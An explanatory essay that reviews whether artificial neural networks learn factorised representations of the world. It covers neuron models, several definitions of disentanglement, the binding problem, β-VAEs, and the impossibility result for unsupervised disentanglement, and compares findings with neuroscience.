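# Do neural networks learn factorised representations, and how closely do they resemble the brain?

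## The argument and the background it needs

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units that pass numbers to one another. Programmers choose which units connect, but training on examples determines how strongly each unit affects the next. Such networks now write text, recognise images and play games. Their name comes from an old comparison with the brain, where nerve cells also form networks and change their connections with experience.

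Researchers disagree about how closely neural networks resemble the brain, and much of the disagreement concerns representations. A representation is the pattern of activity that an input produces inside a network or a brain. Suppose a network receives pictures of coloured shapes. One group of its units might respond only to colour and another only to shape. This representation is factorised because each factor, an aspect of the picture that can change while the others stay fixed, has its own group of units. The network might instead use a joint representation, with a separate code for every combination of colour and shape, such as red square or red circle. With ten colours and ten shapes, the factorised scheme needs twenty codes and the joint scheme needs a hundred. Adding ten sizes raises these numbers to thirty and a thousand.

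Sceptics doubt that artificial networks factorise the world in this way. Many of them also think artificial units are poor copies of neurons, which is a separate objection.

### From neurons to artificial units

The comparison began with logic, when McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, treated the neuron as a switch. They assumed that a neuron either fires or does not, that it fires when a fixed number of its inputs are active at about the same time, and that any active inhibitory input stops it from firing. They also assumed that the only significant delay occurs at the junctions between cells and that the wiring never changes. Under these assumptions, a neuron that needs two active inputs computes "and", a neuron that needs one computes "or", and an inhibitory input supplies "not". McCulloch and Pitts proved that logical expressions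 of a certain form can describe any net without loops, and that for each expression of that form there is a net that realises it. As an illustration, they designed a small net that reproduces a known illusion in which a cold object feels hot when touched briefly.

McCulloch and Pitts knew that real neurons change their thresholds and connections, but their proof replaced them with fictitious neurons that do not. They wrote, "Neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation."

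The perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt publicised in 1958, added learning. As Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* recounts, Rosenblatt gave each connection an adjustable number, its weight, and the machine changed its weights according to whether its predictions were right. Units in current networks are close relatives. Each one multiplies its inputs by their weights, adds the results together with a constant, and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function:

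output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice for f is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, a unit with weights 2 and −3 and no constant outputs 0.5 when its inputs are 1 and 0.5. When both inputs are 1, the total is −1, so the output is zero. Without the nonlinearity, any stack of such units would be equivalent to a single weighted sum.

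Units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs to the next. These outputs are also called activations, and the list of activations in a layer is that layer's representation of the current input.

Training usually starts from random weights. A program runs some examples through the network and computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. It then works out how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss: w ← w − η ∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η sets the size of the step. This is gradient descent, or stochastic gradient descent (SGD) when each step uses a small random batch of examples. Backpropagation is the standard way to calculate all the slopes ∂L/∂w at once, by applying the chain rule of calculus from the output layer back towards the input. The loss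 normally depends on the outputs alone, so unless the designer adds a further penalty, it does not directly favour a factorised internal representation over a tangled one that produces the same outputs.

Large language models use an architecture called the transformer, which splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the next steps in terms of a residual stream, a running vector for each token. Every layer takes its input from the stream through a linear projection and adds its result back in, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and the contributions of all earlier layers. Attention layers move information from one token's stream to another's, while the layers of ordinary units between them process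 each token separately. A final linear step converts the vector into scores for each possible next token.

Two features of this design matter for factorisation. First, the stream can have tens of thousands of dimensions, while a single attention head, one of several that work in parallel in an attention layer, often handles only 64 or 128. Different heads can therefore write to different subspaces, which are sets of directions that later layers can read separately. Second, rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would not change the model's behaviour. Individual coordinates therefore have no special meaning, and a search for one factor per coordinate could miss a cleanly factorised representation.

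### Biological neurons

A biological neuron is a cell that receives signals at synapses, the junctions where other neurons release chemicals that excite or inhibit it. Most of these synapses are on its dendrites, the branches that collect its input. When enough excitation reaches the cell body, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that runs down a long fibre called the axon and triggers the release of chemicals at the far end. According to Quanta Magazine, the human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections.

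Spikes are all-or-none, as McCulloch and Pitts assumed, but the firing rate is graded. For example, a maggot has a neuron that fires faster the more the maggot's body stretches. Modellers usually liken an artificial unit's activation to a firing rate, which leaves out the timing of individual spikes.

Artificial networks also leave out dendrites. Hawkins and Ahmad (2016), in *Why Neurons Have Thousands of Synapses*, contrast the "point neuron" of artificial networks with the pyramidal cell, the most common excitatory neuron in the neocortex. A point neuron takes one weighted sum of all its inputs, whereas a pyramidal cell has thousands of synapses and its dendrites do some processing before signals reach the cell body. Learning is harder to compare, because nobody knows how the brain determines which synapses to change after a success or a failure. *Cellular and subcellular specialization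 enables biology-constrained deep learning* describes this as the credit assignment problem, which backpropagation solves for artificial networks.

### The sceptical argument

In its full form the argument runs as follows.

1. The world is made of parts that recombine. Familiar colours, objects and actions keep turning up in new arrangements.
2. A good representation gives each part its own code and its own mechanism, so that a system can reuse both wherever the part occurs.
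3. Brains represent the world in this way.
4. Networks trained by gradient descent do not.
5. Artificial units and their wiring are too unlike neurons to make up the difference.

Therefore artificial networks lack the organisation that lets brains cope with new combinations, and more training of the same kind will not supply it.

This is a composite. Different groups have defended different pieces of it, and some of them would reject the rest.

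Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, come closest to holding the first four premises together. They argue that people understand the world through building blocks that they can process independently and recombine almost without limit, whereas neural networks learn mostly surface statistics. They place their work in a line of argument that includes Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), Marcus (2003) and Lake and colleagues (2017). Their evidence includes image classifiers that rely on texture more than shape, and game-playing agents that fail at Breakout when the paddle is shifted. All of this evidence predates the current generation of large models.

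Greff and colleagues also identify a gap in the second premise. A network with separate units for red, green, apple and pear would activate all four when shown a red apple beside a green pear, and the same four when shown a green apple beside a red pear. Separate codes for the factors are therefore not enough when a scene contains several objects. The network also needs a way to bind each colour to its shape. They expect to achieve this binding within neural networks by building in suitable inductive biases (tendencies to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well). They do not need the fifth premise.

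*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) argues that conventional training tends to split one concept across several disconnected mechanisms, and to let mechanisms that should be separate interfere with each other. This is a version of the second and fourth premises that emphasises mechanisms. The paper's well-organised comparison systems are also artificial networks, which people bred by picking images they liked. If the argument is right, then, the problem lies in how people train networks rather than in what networks are made of. The paper's claims about human brains are speculative.

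Parr, Sajid and Friston (2020), in *Modules or Mean-Fields?*, argue that the brain's functional anatomy arises from factorisation rather than from a set of specialised modules. They use a method from physics that approximates a complicated probability distribution over many variables by a product of simpler ones, q(x) = q(x₁)q(x₂)…, in which each factor depends on the others only through their averages. *Computational Neuropsychology and Bayesian Inference* gives the standard example, the division of the visual system into a "what" stream and a "where" stream. A brain can identify an object without knowing where it is, so it can handle the two separately. Parr and colleagues support their claim with theory and small simulations, and they caution against reading it as a model of the brain. Their work shows why a factorised brain would make sense, but whether recordings from neurons support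 the claim is a separate question.

Support for the fifth premise comes mostly from people who study biological tissue. Matthew Cobb, a historian of science, told Quanta Magazine that the McCulloch and Pitts framework is "complete rubbish" as an account of how nervous systems are wired. Mac Shine, a systems neurobiologist, pointed to neuromodulators, slow, widely spread chemicals that shift whole brain regions from one mode of working to another, and saw no obvious place for them in an artificial network. Srikanth Ramaswamy, who heads a neural circuits laboratory, thinks more biological detail would help artificial networks reason. Tomaso Poggio, a founder of computational neuroscience, called artificial neurons caricatures.

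Scientists agree that the units in neural networks are unlike neurons, but disagree about which differences matter. In *The Thousand Brains Project*, Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins (2024) describe a system they are building on principles they call fundamentally different from those of deep learning. Its repeating modules imitate the columns of the neocortex, store what they learn as features at locations in a coordinate system, and learn by quick association. The researchers consider organisation the important difference and see no need to simulate neurons' electrical spikes.

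Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, go further and argue that surprisingly few biological details shape the algorithms a brain learns, though they describe this thesis as "a long way from substantiated". They separate details that constrain an algorithm from those that only help run it. A computer's finite memory limits its programs, for example, but the chemical treatment of its silicon, though vital, does not. They argue that the constraining details in brains include that firing rates cannot be negative and that activity uses energy, both of which are easy to add to an artificial network. If pushed, they would guess that spikes, ion channels and dendrites play a lesser role in most known cases.

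Even if artificial units are crude, networks of them may still learn factorised representations. Concluding that they don't requires the further assumption that the missing biology either produces factorised codes or serves the same function in another way. The lists of differences between neurons and units do not establish this.

### Four levels of resemblance

Neuroscientists often sort explanations by David Marr's three levels: the problem a system solves, the algorithm it uses and the physical implementation. A slightly different division is more practical for comparing a network with a brain. It has four levels, and a match at one does not imply a match at another. The first is single units, and what each computes from its inputs. The second is circuits and learning rules, which covers both the wiring and how connections change. The third is population codes, the patterns of activity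 across many units. One test at this level is whether two objects that evoke similar patterns in the brain also do so in the network. The fourth is behaviour, the outputs that each system gives to the same inputs.

Behaviour is the easiest level to match and the least informative about the other levels. McCulloch and Pitts noted that indefinitely many nets of different shapes realise any one of their logical expressions. They also showed that two rules for inhibition, one that blocks a neuron outright and one that only raises its threshold, lead to nets with the same results, apart from timing. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* (Bernard, 2023) describes a biological example, the work of Prinz, Bucher and Marder on the pyloric rhythm, which drives part of the crustacean stomach. Their simulated circuits had very different ion channels and synapses but produced nearly the same rhythm, and recordings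 showed that real animals vary in a similar way.

Networks can behave identically and still have different population codes. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) proves this for networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity, where the output is y = W₂W₁x and the hidden representation is h = W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves every output unchanged but turns the hidden representation into Qh. Braun, Grant and Saxe used this freedom to arrange a network's hidden representations of a set of items in the shape of an elephant while the network still placed each item correctly in a hierarchy. Conversely, changing only W₂ can give the network a different function while leaving its hidden representations identical. Kumar and colleagues give a nonlinear example in which two networks draw the same picture of a skull,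 one through orderly, symmetrical steps and the other through a patchwork.

Two population codes can match even when their individual units respond differently. A common measure of a population code is the table of similarities between the patterns that different inputs evoke, HᵀH, where each column of H is one pattern. Rotating all the patterns together changes how the individual units respond but leaves this table unchanged. In the brain, place cells fire when an animal is in a particular spot, while grid cells fire at many regularly spaced spots. Whittington and Dorrell mention that standard low-dimensional summaries of the two populations' activity can nevertheless look much alike.

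A layer of a network and an area of cortex might also carry the same information in the same format but differ in what later stages do with it. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between activity that carries information, activity that carries it in a usable format, and activity that the system actually uses. For example, the output of the retina contains the identity of an object, but no simple linear readout can extract it.

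Artificial networks and brains seem to differ most in how they learn. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) lists standard objections to backpropagation as a theory of the cortex: it needs separate forward and backward phases, stored activations, and feedback connections that exactly mirror the forward ones. A real synapse can use only the signals available to it, and *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) concludes that no rule that respects such limits yet matches the scale and generality of backpropagation. The gap may be narrower than it looks. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* (Max, Jaras and colleagues, 2026) presents a model of cortical circuitry that implements backpropagation, with some cells carrying the representation and others the error. *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer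 interface task* reports recordings consistent with teaching signals tailored to individual neurons. The model shows only that cortex could learn this way, and the recordings don't prove that it does.

Even if a network matched the brain's units and learning rule perfectly, that would not determine the code it learns. Whittington and Dorrell discuss an example from Jarvis and colleagues, a variant of the "exclusive or" problem, in which the correct answer is yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. A third input also indicates the answer, separating the yes and no cases by a margin Δ. When Δ is large, a small ReLU network learns to rely on the third input and uses two hidden units, but when Δ is small, it uses four, one for each data point.

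The levels are still related in practice. Braun and colleagues found that if a linear network solves its task with the smallest possible weights, the task and its data completely determine the table of similarities. Robustness to noise in the weights also forces the representation to reflect the task, but robustness to noise in the inputs and good performance on new examples do not. So similar behaviour can be evidence of a similar code, provided both systems are under the right pressures. Whittington and Dorrell suspect that brains and trained networks are often under such pressures, which would explain why the two sometimes arrive at similar codes when so many others would work.

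## What it means for a representation to be factorised

Researchers use "factorised" for at least five different properties, and a network can have some of them without the others. A set of nine objects is enough to show the differences. The objects are squares, circles and triangles, each in red, green or blue. A joint code for them has nine units, one for each object, while a factorised code has three units for colour and three for shape, so a red square turns on "red" and "square".

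Patterns in the factorised code add up. Take the red square's pattern, subtract the red circle's and add the blue circle's, and the result is exactly the blue square's:

(red + square) − (red + circle) + (blue + circle) = blue + square

In the joint code, the same sum leaves two units at 1 and a third at −1, which matches no object. But colour is easy to read from either code. Adding the outputs of the joint code's three red units shows whether an object is red, so a researcher who can decode colour with a weighted sum still doesn't know which code the network has.

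### Five definitions

The statistical definition requires the parts of a code, z₁ and z₂, to be independent, meaning that knowing one gives no information about the other, so p(z₁, z₂) = p(z₁)p(z₂). If all nine objects are equally common, the colour and shape parts of the factorised code are independent, because each combination has a probability of 1/9 = 1/3 × 1/3. Single units within one part are not independent, since "green" is always off when "red" is on. The joint code's nine units are not independent for the same reason.

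In a disentangled code, each unit varies with only one factor, as in the six-unit code. Some researchers also want each factor to occupy only one unit. Colour would then have a single unit that outputs, for example, 1 for red, 2 for green and 3 for blue. This arbitrarily places green between red and blue, and no single threshold could separate green from the other two.

A looser definition gives each factor its own orthogonal subspace, regardless of what individual units do. The pattern for an object is then the sum of a colour part and a shape part, and changing the colour moves the pattern only within the colour subspace. Together, the subspaces must account for all the variation between patterns, because the joint code also contains a colour subspace and a shape subspace. Its patterns vary in eight dimensions, of which two depend on colour alone and two on shape alone, all at right angles.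 The other four depend on the particular combination of colour and shape, and they carry half of the variance if all objects are equally common.

Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, started from changes to the world. Their example is a grid on which one object can move horizontally, move vertically or change colour, and returns to where it began after enough steps of any kind. Each kind of change forms a group, a set of changes that one can combine and undo. Let f(w) be the representation of a world state w, and let g be a change such as "next colour". A representation is disentangled if it meets two conditions:

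- Changing the world and then representing it gives the same result as representing it and then making a matching change inside the network: f(g·w) = g·f(w).
- The representation splits into subspaces, and each group of changes affects only its own subspace.

In the nine-object world, "next colour" turns red into green, green into blue and blue into red. In the factorised code, this change moves activity from one colour unit to the next and leaves the shape units unchanged. In the joint code, it moves activity from, for example, the red-square unit to the green-square unit, and the four leftover dimensions respond to changes in either colour or shape. *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement* (2020) restates, for trained encoders, a stricter, linear version of the definition, which also requires each change to act on its subspace through multiplication by a matrix.

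The symmetry-based definition rules out some separations that seem natural. Turning an object 90 degrees about one axis and then about another gives a different result from making the same turns in reverse order, so three-dimensional rotations do not split by axis and must share a subspace. The definition also depends on which groups a researcher starts with. Suppose one change moves both colour and shape one step forward, and another moves colour forward and shape back. Together, these changes can also reach all nine objects. A code with a separate subspace for each change would count as disentangled with respect to that split, although no unit in it would encode colour alone. Higgins and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They assume the world has a natural split and suggest that an agent could discover it by acting and seeing what stays the same.

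The remaining definition concerns mechanisms, meaning what a network does with its codes. Kumar and colleagues call a network unified and factored if it performs each function in one place, reuses it wherever it applies, and keeps separate functions from interfering. A network that counted bricks with one mechanism and apples with another would not meet this definition. In the nine-object world, a network with factorised mechanisms would use the same mechanism to handle redness in squares, circles and triangles. Kumar and colleagues look for such mechanisms by varying a network's individual weights, rather than its activity, and observing how the output changes.

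### Rotating the code

A rotation shows how far these definitions differ. Pair the red unit with the square unit, green with circle and blue with triangle, and rotate each pair by 45 degrees. If c and s are the outputs of a colour unit and its partner, the two new units are:

u = (c − s)/√2 and v = (c + s)/√2

In the red–square pair, a red triangle now gives u = 0.71 and v = 0.71, and a blue square gives u = −0.71 and v = 0.71. Since v is the same for both objects, it tracks neither redness nor squareness. A later layer can still recover redness and squareness exactly, because (u + v)/√2 equals c and (v − u)/√2 equals s.

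| Definition | Joint code | Factorised code | Rotated code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent parts (all objects equally common) | No | Yes, colour part and shape part | Yes for the rotated subspaces, no for u and v |
| Single units follow one factor | No | Yes | No |
| One orthogonal subspace per factor, nothing left over | No | Yes | Yes |
| Symmetry-based | No | Yes | Yes |
| Factorised mechanisms | Depends on later layers | Depends on later layers | Depends on later layers |

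The units u and v are dependent here because when u is 0, v is either 0 or 1.41, never 0.71. If c and s instead had independent bell-curve distributions of equal spread, u and v would also be independent, and no statistical test could distinguish the rotated code from the original.

The rotated code also has negative outputs, which a layer of ReLU units cannot produce but a transformer's residual stream can. The residual stream's coordinates have no special meaning, so the subspace and symmetry-based definitions are the fairer tests for it.

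### Circular and correlated factors

Hues form a circle. On a straight axis from 0 to 360 degrees, hues of 10 and 350 degrees are 340 degrees apart, although they look almost the same. Two units that output cos h and sin h for a hue h keep them close. This code satisfies the symmetry-based definition but breaks any rule that each factor must have only one unit. When Higgins and colleagues trained a network on pictures of their grid world, it learned roughly separate axes for the two positions and the colour but did not capture the way each one wraps around. Representing each factor as a circle, which takes six numbers in all, would have preserved this. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) explores whether language models have features of this kind. The paper calls a feature irreducible if it does not split into lower-dimensional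 features that are either independent or never active together.

Overall disentanglement scores can miss a network's failure to represent a circular factor, such as hue, as a full circle. Gupta, Gao and Tolooshams (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Local Isometry and Topology*, trained a β-VAE, a standard network for learning disentangled codes, on pictures of an object that varied in hue and size. The output most closely tied to hue covered only an arc of the circle. The information it shared with hue scored 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.89 for a map with a built-in circular axis. Yet the β-VAE came close to the map on one overall disentanglement score and did better on another.

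Even when factors such as hue and size vary independently, they are also not guaranteed to form a grid of equal steps. A change of hue alters every pixel of an object, whereas a change of size alters only its edge. Gupta and colleagues calculated that the effect of hue on the picture grows in proportion to the object's size, while the effect of size grows only with the square root of the object's size. No fixed choice of units therefore makes the two effects equal at every size.

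Correlated factors are a problem mainly for the statistical definition. If most squares in the training pictures are red, the six-unit code still describes every object correctly, but its colour and shape parts are no longer independent, and making them independent would distort the code. The symmetry-based definition avoids this problem because it depends on which changes are possible, not on how often each object appears.

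Correlation between two properties can also distort the measured angle between their directions. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) examined how Qwen2.5-Math, a language model with extra training on mathematical text, represents the numbers 1 to 9. The direction separating odd from even numbers was at 88.8 degrees to the direction for magnitude, but the direction separating primes from composites was at only 68.8 degrees. The smaller angle does not necessarily mean that the model mixes primality with magnitude. The paper drew each category's direction between the average representations of its two groups. Odd and even numbers up to 9 both average 5, but the primes average 4.25 and the composites 6.75. The prime–composite direction would therefore tilt towards magnitude even if the model stored the two properties at right angles.

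### The binding problem

The six-unit code works well for one object, but with two it runs into the binding problem, which Greff and colleagues illustrate with apples and pears. The patterns for a red square and a blue circle add up to the same total as those for a blue square and a red circle. *A Neuro-vector-symbolic Architecture for Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* (2022) describes the result as "ghost" memories of objects that were never there. The joint code avoids this problem because each scene activates its own pair of units. The factorised code needs fewer units because objects share them, but this sharing also loses the information about which colour goes with which shape.

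One remedy is to multiply each of an object's three colour values by each of its three shape values before adding objects together. This gives a three-by-three table with a single 1 in it, and adding the tables for several objects preserves which colour goes with which shape. But the table has nine entries, one for each combination of colour and shape, so this method builds the joint code from the factorised one.

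Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, found something similar in DINOv2-Large, a transformer image model. They defined binding information as the information a representation contains about which combinations of features are present in a scene. Each of their test pictures contained 18 of 64 possible coloured shapes, and they used probes, small models trained to read information from a network's activity. The model's summary token, one vector for the whole picture, held 48.5% of the binding information. The tokens for individual patches together held 92.2%, which makes sense because different objects fall in different patches.

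Beyond what followed from the list of colours and shapes present, a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the summary token's values, recovered only 0.8% of the information about which colour went with which shape, while a probe that multiplied pairs of values recovered 37.9%. Huang and colleagues still recovered most of this when they restricted the second probe to multiplying one reading for each colour by one for each shape. The probes measure what information the token contains, and the model may not use all of it.

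In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) link binding errors directly to factorised codes. They showed Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures, one coloured shape at a time and compared the similarities among its activity patterns with those expected from an ideal factorised code and an ideal joint code. The correlation was 0.93 with the factorised code and 0.63 with the joint one. The second figure overstates the resemblance to a joint code, because in both ideals every object is most similar to itself. When the model searched a crowded picture for a target, its attention went mainly to other objects with the target's colour or shape. Training it to write down each object's coordinates in turn eliminated the errors. People make similar mistakes when they have to judge a crowded scene quickly, and avoid them by attending to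 one object at a time.

A network can also tag the features of each object. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found that models of this type bind features with spatial indices, which mark an object's location regardless of what the object is. They traced binding errors to failures of these indices. A factorised code can therefore represent several objects, but only if a separate mechanism records which features belong together.

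### Explicit and emergent factorisation

Factorisation is explicit when a designer imposes it through the architecture or the training objective. The circular map that Gupta and colleagues built is an example, since they supplied the shape of the factors in advance. (Confusingly, neuroscientists also call information "explicit" when a linear readout can extract it, as Baker and colleagues note.)

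A training objective can also encourage structure in a representation without specifying any factors. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained a second network to compress and rebuild the activity of a main network, and rewarded the main network for activity that was easy to rebuild. With this extra reward, a small transformer learning division in modular arithmetic reached 99% accuracy on unseen problems in about a twelfth of the usual training steps. The method helps generalisation, but it is less clear whether it gives each factor its own subspace, because activity can be easy to compress for other reasons.

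Factorisation is emergent when it appears without the training requiring it. For example, Qwen2.5-Math represents whether a number is odd or even at right angles to its magnitude, though it was not trained explicitly to do so. Emergent cases are the important ones for assessing the sceptical claim that ordinary training does not produce factorised codes. Explicit cases show only that gradient descent can reach such codes with help.

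### When activity and mechanisms differ

A network can start from a factorised code and then lose its benefit in later layers. For example, the six units could feed a layer of nine, one for each combination of colour and shape, each with a weight of 1 from its colour, a weight of 1 from its shape and a constant of −1. The red-square unit then outputs ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1 for a red square and 0 for every other object. If the network learns a separate answer for each of the nine units, nothing it learns about red squares carries over to red circles. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) reports a failure of this sort. Its networks received separate codes for an x and a y coordinate and had to draw the corresponding image, but they failed on combinations outside the training region. The deeper layers seemed to mix the coordinates again or to rely on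 memorised local patterns.

The reverse, joint activity with a shared mechanism, is just as easy to build. A network with the joint code can add up its three red units and use that one sum for everything that depends on redness. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that common tools would misread such cases. One such tool, the sparse autoencoder, rewrites a model's activity as a sum of as few features as possible. It can describe each of the nine objects with one combined feature or two separate ones, so it will tend to use the combined features even if later layers read colour and shape separately. This is a thought experiment, but it follows directly from what sparse autoencoders optimise.

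*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem in a network trained to classify inputs by an easy feature and a hard one. The network classified new examples correctly by both features, but the easy one explained over 50% of the variance in its last hidden layer and the hard one about 5%. A researcher who looked only at the largest patterns of activity would therefore have missed half of what the network did. The paper's extreme example is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The arithmetic is orderly, but anyone who recorded the intermediate patterns without the key would see only noise.

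## Whether factors can be recovered from data without labels

All of these definitions start from known factors, such as colour and shape. A network that learns from pictures alone would have to discover the factors itself. In the late 2010s many researchers tried to build networks that could do this, and most started from the variational autoencoder.

### The variational autoencoder and β

An autoencoder has two networks. The encoder compresses each input, such as a picture, into a short list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the input from that list. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder gives a mean μ and a spread σ for each number instead of a single value. The decoder then receives a random draw for each number, z = μ + σε, where ε is noise from a standard bell curve (mean 0, spread 1).

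Training maximises the average of this quantity over all pictures:

E[log p(x|z)] − β KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term is high when the decoder, given z, assigns a high probability to the original picture x, so it rewards accurate rebuilding. In the second term, q(z|x) is the set of bell curves that the encoder produces for x, and p(z) is a fixed reference, an independent standard bell curve for each unit. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q(z|x) departs from p(z). For a unit whose bell curve has mean μ and variance σ², it equals ½(μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1).

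The KL term is zero for a unit with μ = 0 and σ = 1, but that unit sends the decoder only noise. For a unit with μ = 1 and σ = 0.1, the term is 2.3 nats (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits). The KL term in effect penalises units for carrying information, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

An ordinary VAE has β = 1. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) raised it in *β-VAE*, expecting that a tight limit on information and a reference whose units are independent would push the network towards the most economical description of the data, with a separate unit for each independent factor. The right value depended on the dataset. Their published examples used 250 for photographs of celebrities and 5 for pictures of chairs. At high values, the rebuilt pictures also lost fine detail.

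Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, investigated why β-VAE separates factors. They trained networks on pictures of a blurry dot that varied only in horizontal and vertical position. With β = 1, the network spread the two coordinates over four units, and a small change in one unit sometimes made the dot jump. With β = 150, it used two units and the dot moved smoothly. A high β penalises the information in the code more heavily, so the bell curves that the encoder assigns to different pictures are wide and overlap, and the decoder often confuses neighbouring codes. These confusions cause the least reconstruction error when neighbouring codes belong to similar pictures.

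That accounts for the smoothness but not for the alignment with factors, since a smooth code stays smooth when rotated. Burgess and colleagues suggested that alignment comes from differences in how much each factor affects the pixels. They gave a simplified model the true factors of dSprites, a standard set of images of white shapes on black, and let it pass on increasing amounts of information. At 3.1 nats it reproduced only the position of the shape. It also reproduced size by 7.3 nats, the kind of shape by 15.4 and rotation by 23.8. Because the model was given the true factors, this shows how training divides limited capacity among them, but not that a network would find them unaided.

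Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, found that these differences lead to alignment because the encoder in practice sets its noise separately for each unit. In its idealised form, the VAE objective has the same value however one rotates the code, provided the decoder undoes the rotation. Setting the noise separately for each unit makes the value depend on the rotation.

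Suppose one factor changes the picture ten times as much as another, and the two changes are at right angles. Let σ₁ and σ₂ be the spreads of the noise in two units. If each factor has its own unit, the noise adds a squared error of 100σ₁² + σ₂². If the units lie at 45 degrees to the factors, the error is 50.5σ₁² + 50.5σ₂². For small noise, the KL penalty depends on the spreads only through their product, p. For a given p, the smallest possible error is 20p with aligned units and 101p with rotated ones. If both factors change the picture equally, aligned and rotated units give the same error.

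A β-VAE favours directions that differ in their effect on the pixels, much as principal component analysis (PCA) picks out the directions in which data vary most. These directions may or may not be the factors. *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences for representation* (Kalinin, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with a simplified VAE in which each class of data has a single typical example. Adding separate noise to each latent axis can line the classes up with the axes, but that alone does not separate physical factors.

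Kalinin's analysis also shows how β can be too high. When a single unit encodes two equally common classes at +a and −a, their codes merge once β exceeds a²/σₓ², where σₓ² is the error variance the decoder assumes. Something similar may have happened to the β-VAEs that Gupta and colleagues trained on pictures varying in hue and size. Modularity, a score from 0 to 1 for how far each unit carries information about only one factor, fell from 0.98 at β = 15 to 0.29 at β = 20.

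### The impossibility theorem

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that no objective can recover the factors from every dataset without labels. If data come from two or more independent, continuous factors, there are infinitely many ways to scramble those factors into new variables that have exactly the same joint distribution, even though each new variable depends on every old one.

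The proof is easiest to follow when the factors are two standard bell curves, c for colour and s for size. Their joint density is

p(c, s) = (1/2π) exp(−(c² + s²)/2)

which depends only on the distance from the origin. The 45-degree rotation from the previous section, u = (c − s)/√2 and v = (c + s)/√2, preserves that distance, so u and v are also independent standard bell curves.

Two different generators (processes that turn factors into data) can produce the same pictures equally often. One draws from c and s, while the other starts with u and v and rotates them back to c and s before drawing. An algorithm that receives only the pictures cannot tell which generator produced them, however many it receives. If the true factors are u and v, a code with one unit for c and another for s mixes u and v in each unit.

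For other distributions, Locatello and colleagues convert each factor to its percentile, convert the percentiles to values on a standard bell curve, rotate, and then reverse the two conversions. Suppose two factors are uniform between 0 and 1 and have values 0.9 and 0.5. On the bell curve these become 1.28 and 0. The rotation turns both into 0.91, which converts back to 0.82. If the first factor were 0.5 instead of 0.9, both new values would be 0.5 instead of 0.82, so changing one true factor changes both new ones.

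Locatello and colleagues credit Hyvärinen and Pajunen with a similar result from 1999. They also point out that the main limit of their own result is that it allows any generator. Real generators may have structure that excludes the scrambled alternative, and *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that some models may naturally settle on the true factors. This requires the model to have an inductive bias towards one solution, and the data to be of the kind for which that solution is correct.

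### The experiment with 12,000 models

Locatello and colleagues also tested whether the methods of the time had suitable biases. They compared six variants of the VAE on seven datasets, with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds for each. This meant training more than 12,000 models, which would take about two and a half years on one graphics processor.

The variants differed mainly in what they penalised. Averaged over the data, the KL term splits into two parts:

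average KL = I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

I(x; z) is the information the code carries about the picture, and q(z) is the distribution of codes over the whole dataset. Raising β therefore penalises this information as well as dependence between the units. Two of the variants, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, add a penalty on the dependence alone, KL(q(z) ‖ q(z₁)q(z₂)…).

The penalties mostly made the random draws z less correlated, as intended. But researchers normally use the means μ as the representation, and these generally became more correlated as the penalty grew.

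The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores, averaged over the datasets. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. With a lucky seed, a model trained with a poor penalty strength could score higher than one trained with a good one.

Locatello and colleagues also found no reliable way to pick out the good runs without labels. Reconstruction error and the other quantities available during training had no consistent relation to disentanglement. They then took the setting that had scored best in one test and compared it with a randomly chosen model. The selected setting did at least as well in 80.7% of trials when only the seed changed, in 59.3% when the dataset changed, and in 54.9% when both the dataset and the measure of disentanglement changed. Higher scores also did not reliably reduce the number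 of labelled examples that a later classifier needed, though this does not measure how well a model handles new combinations of factors.

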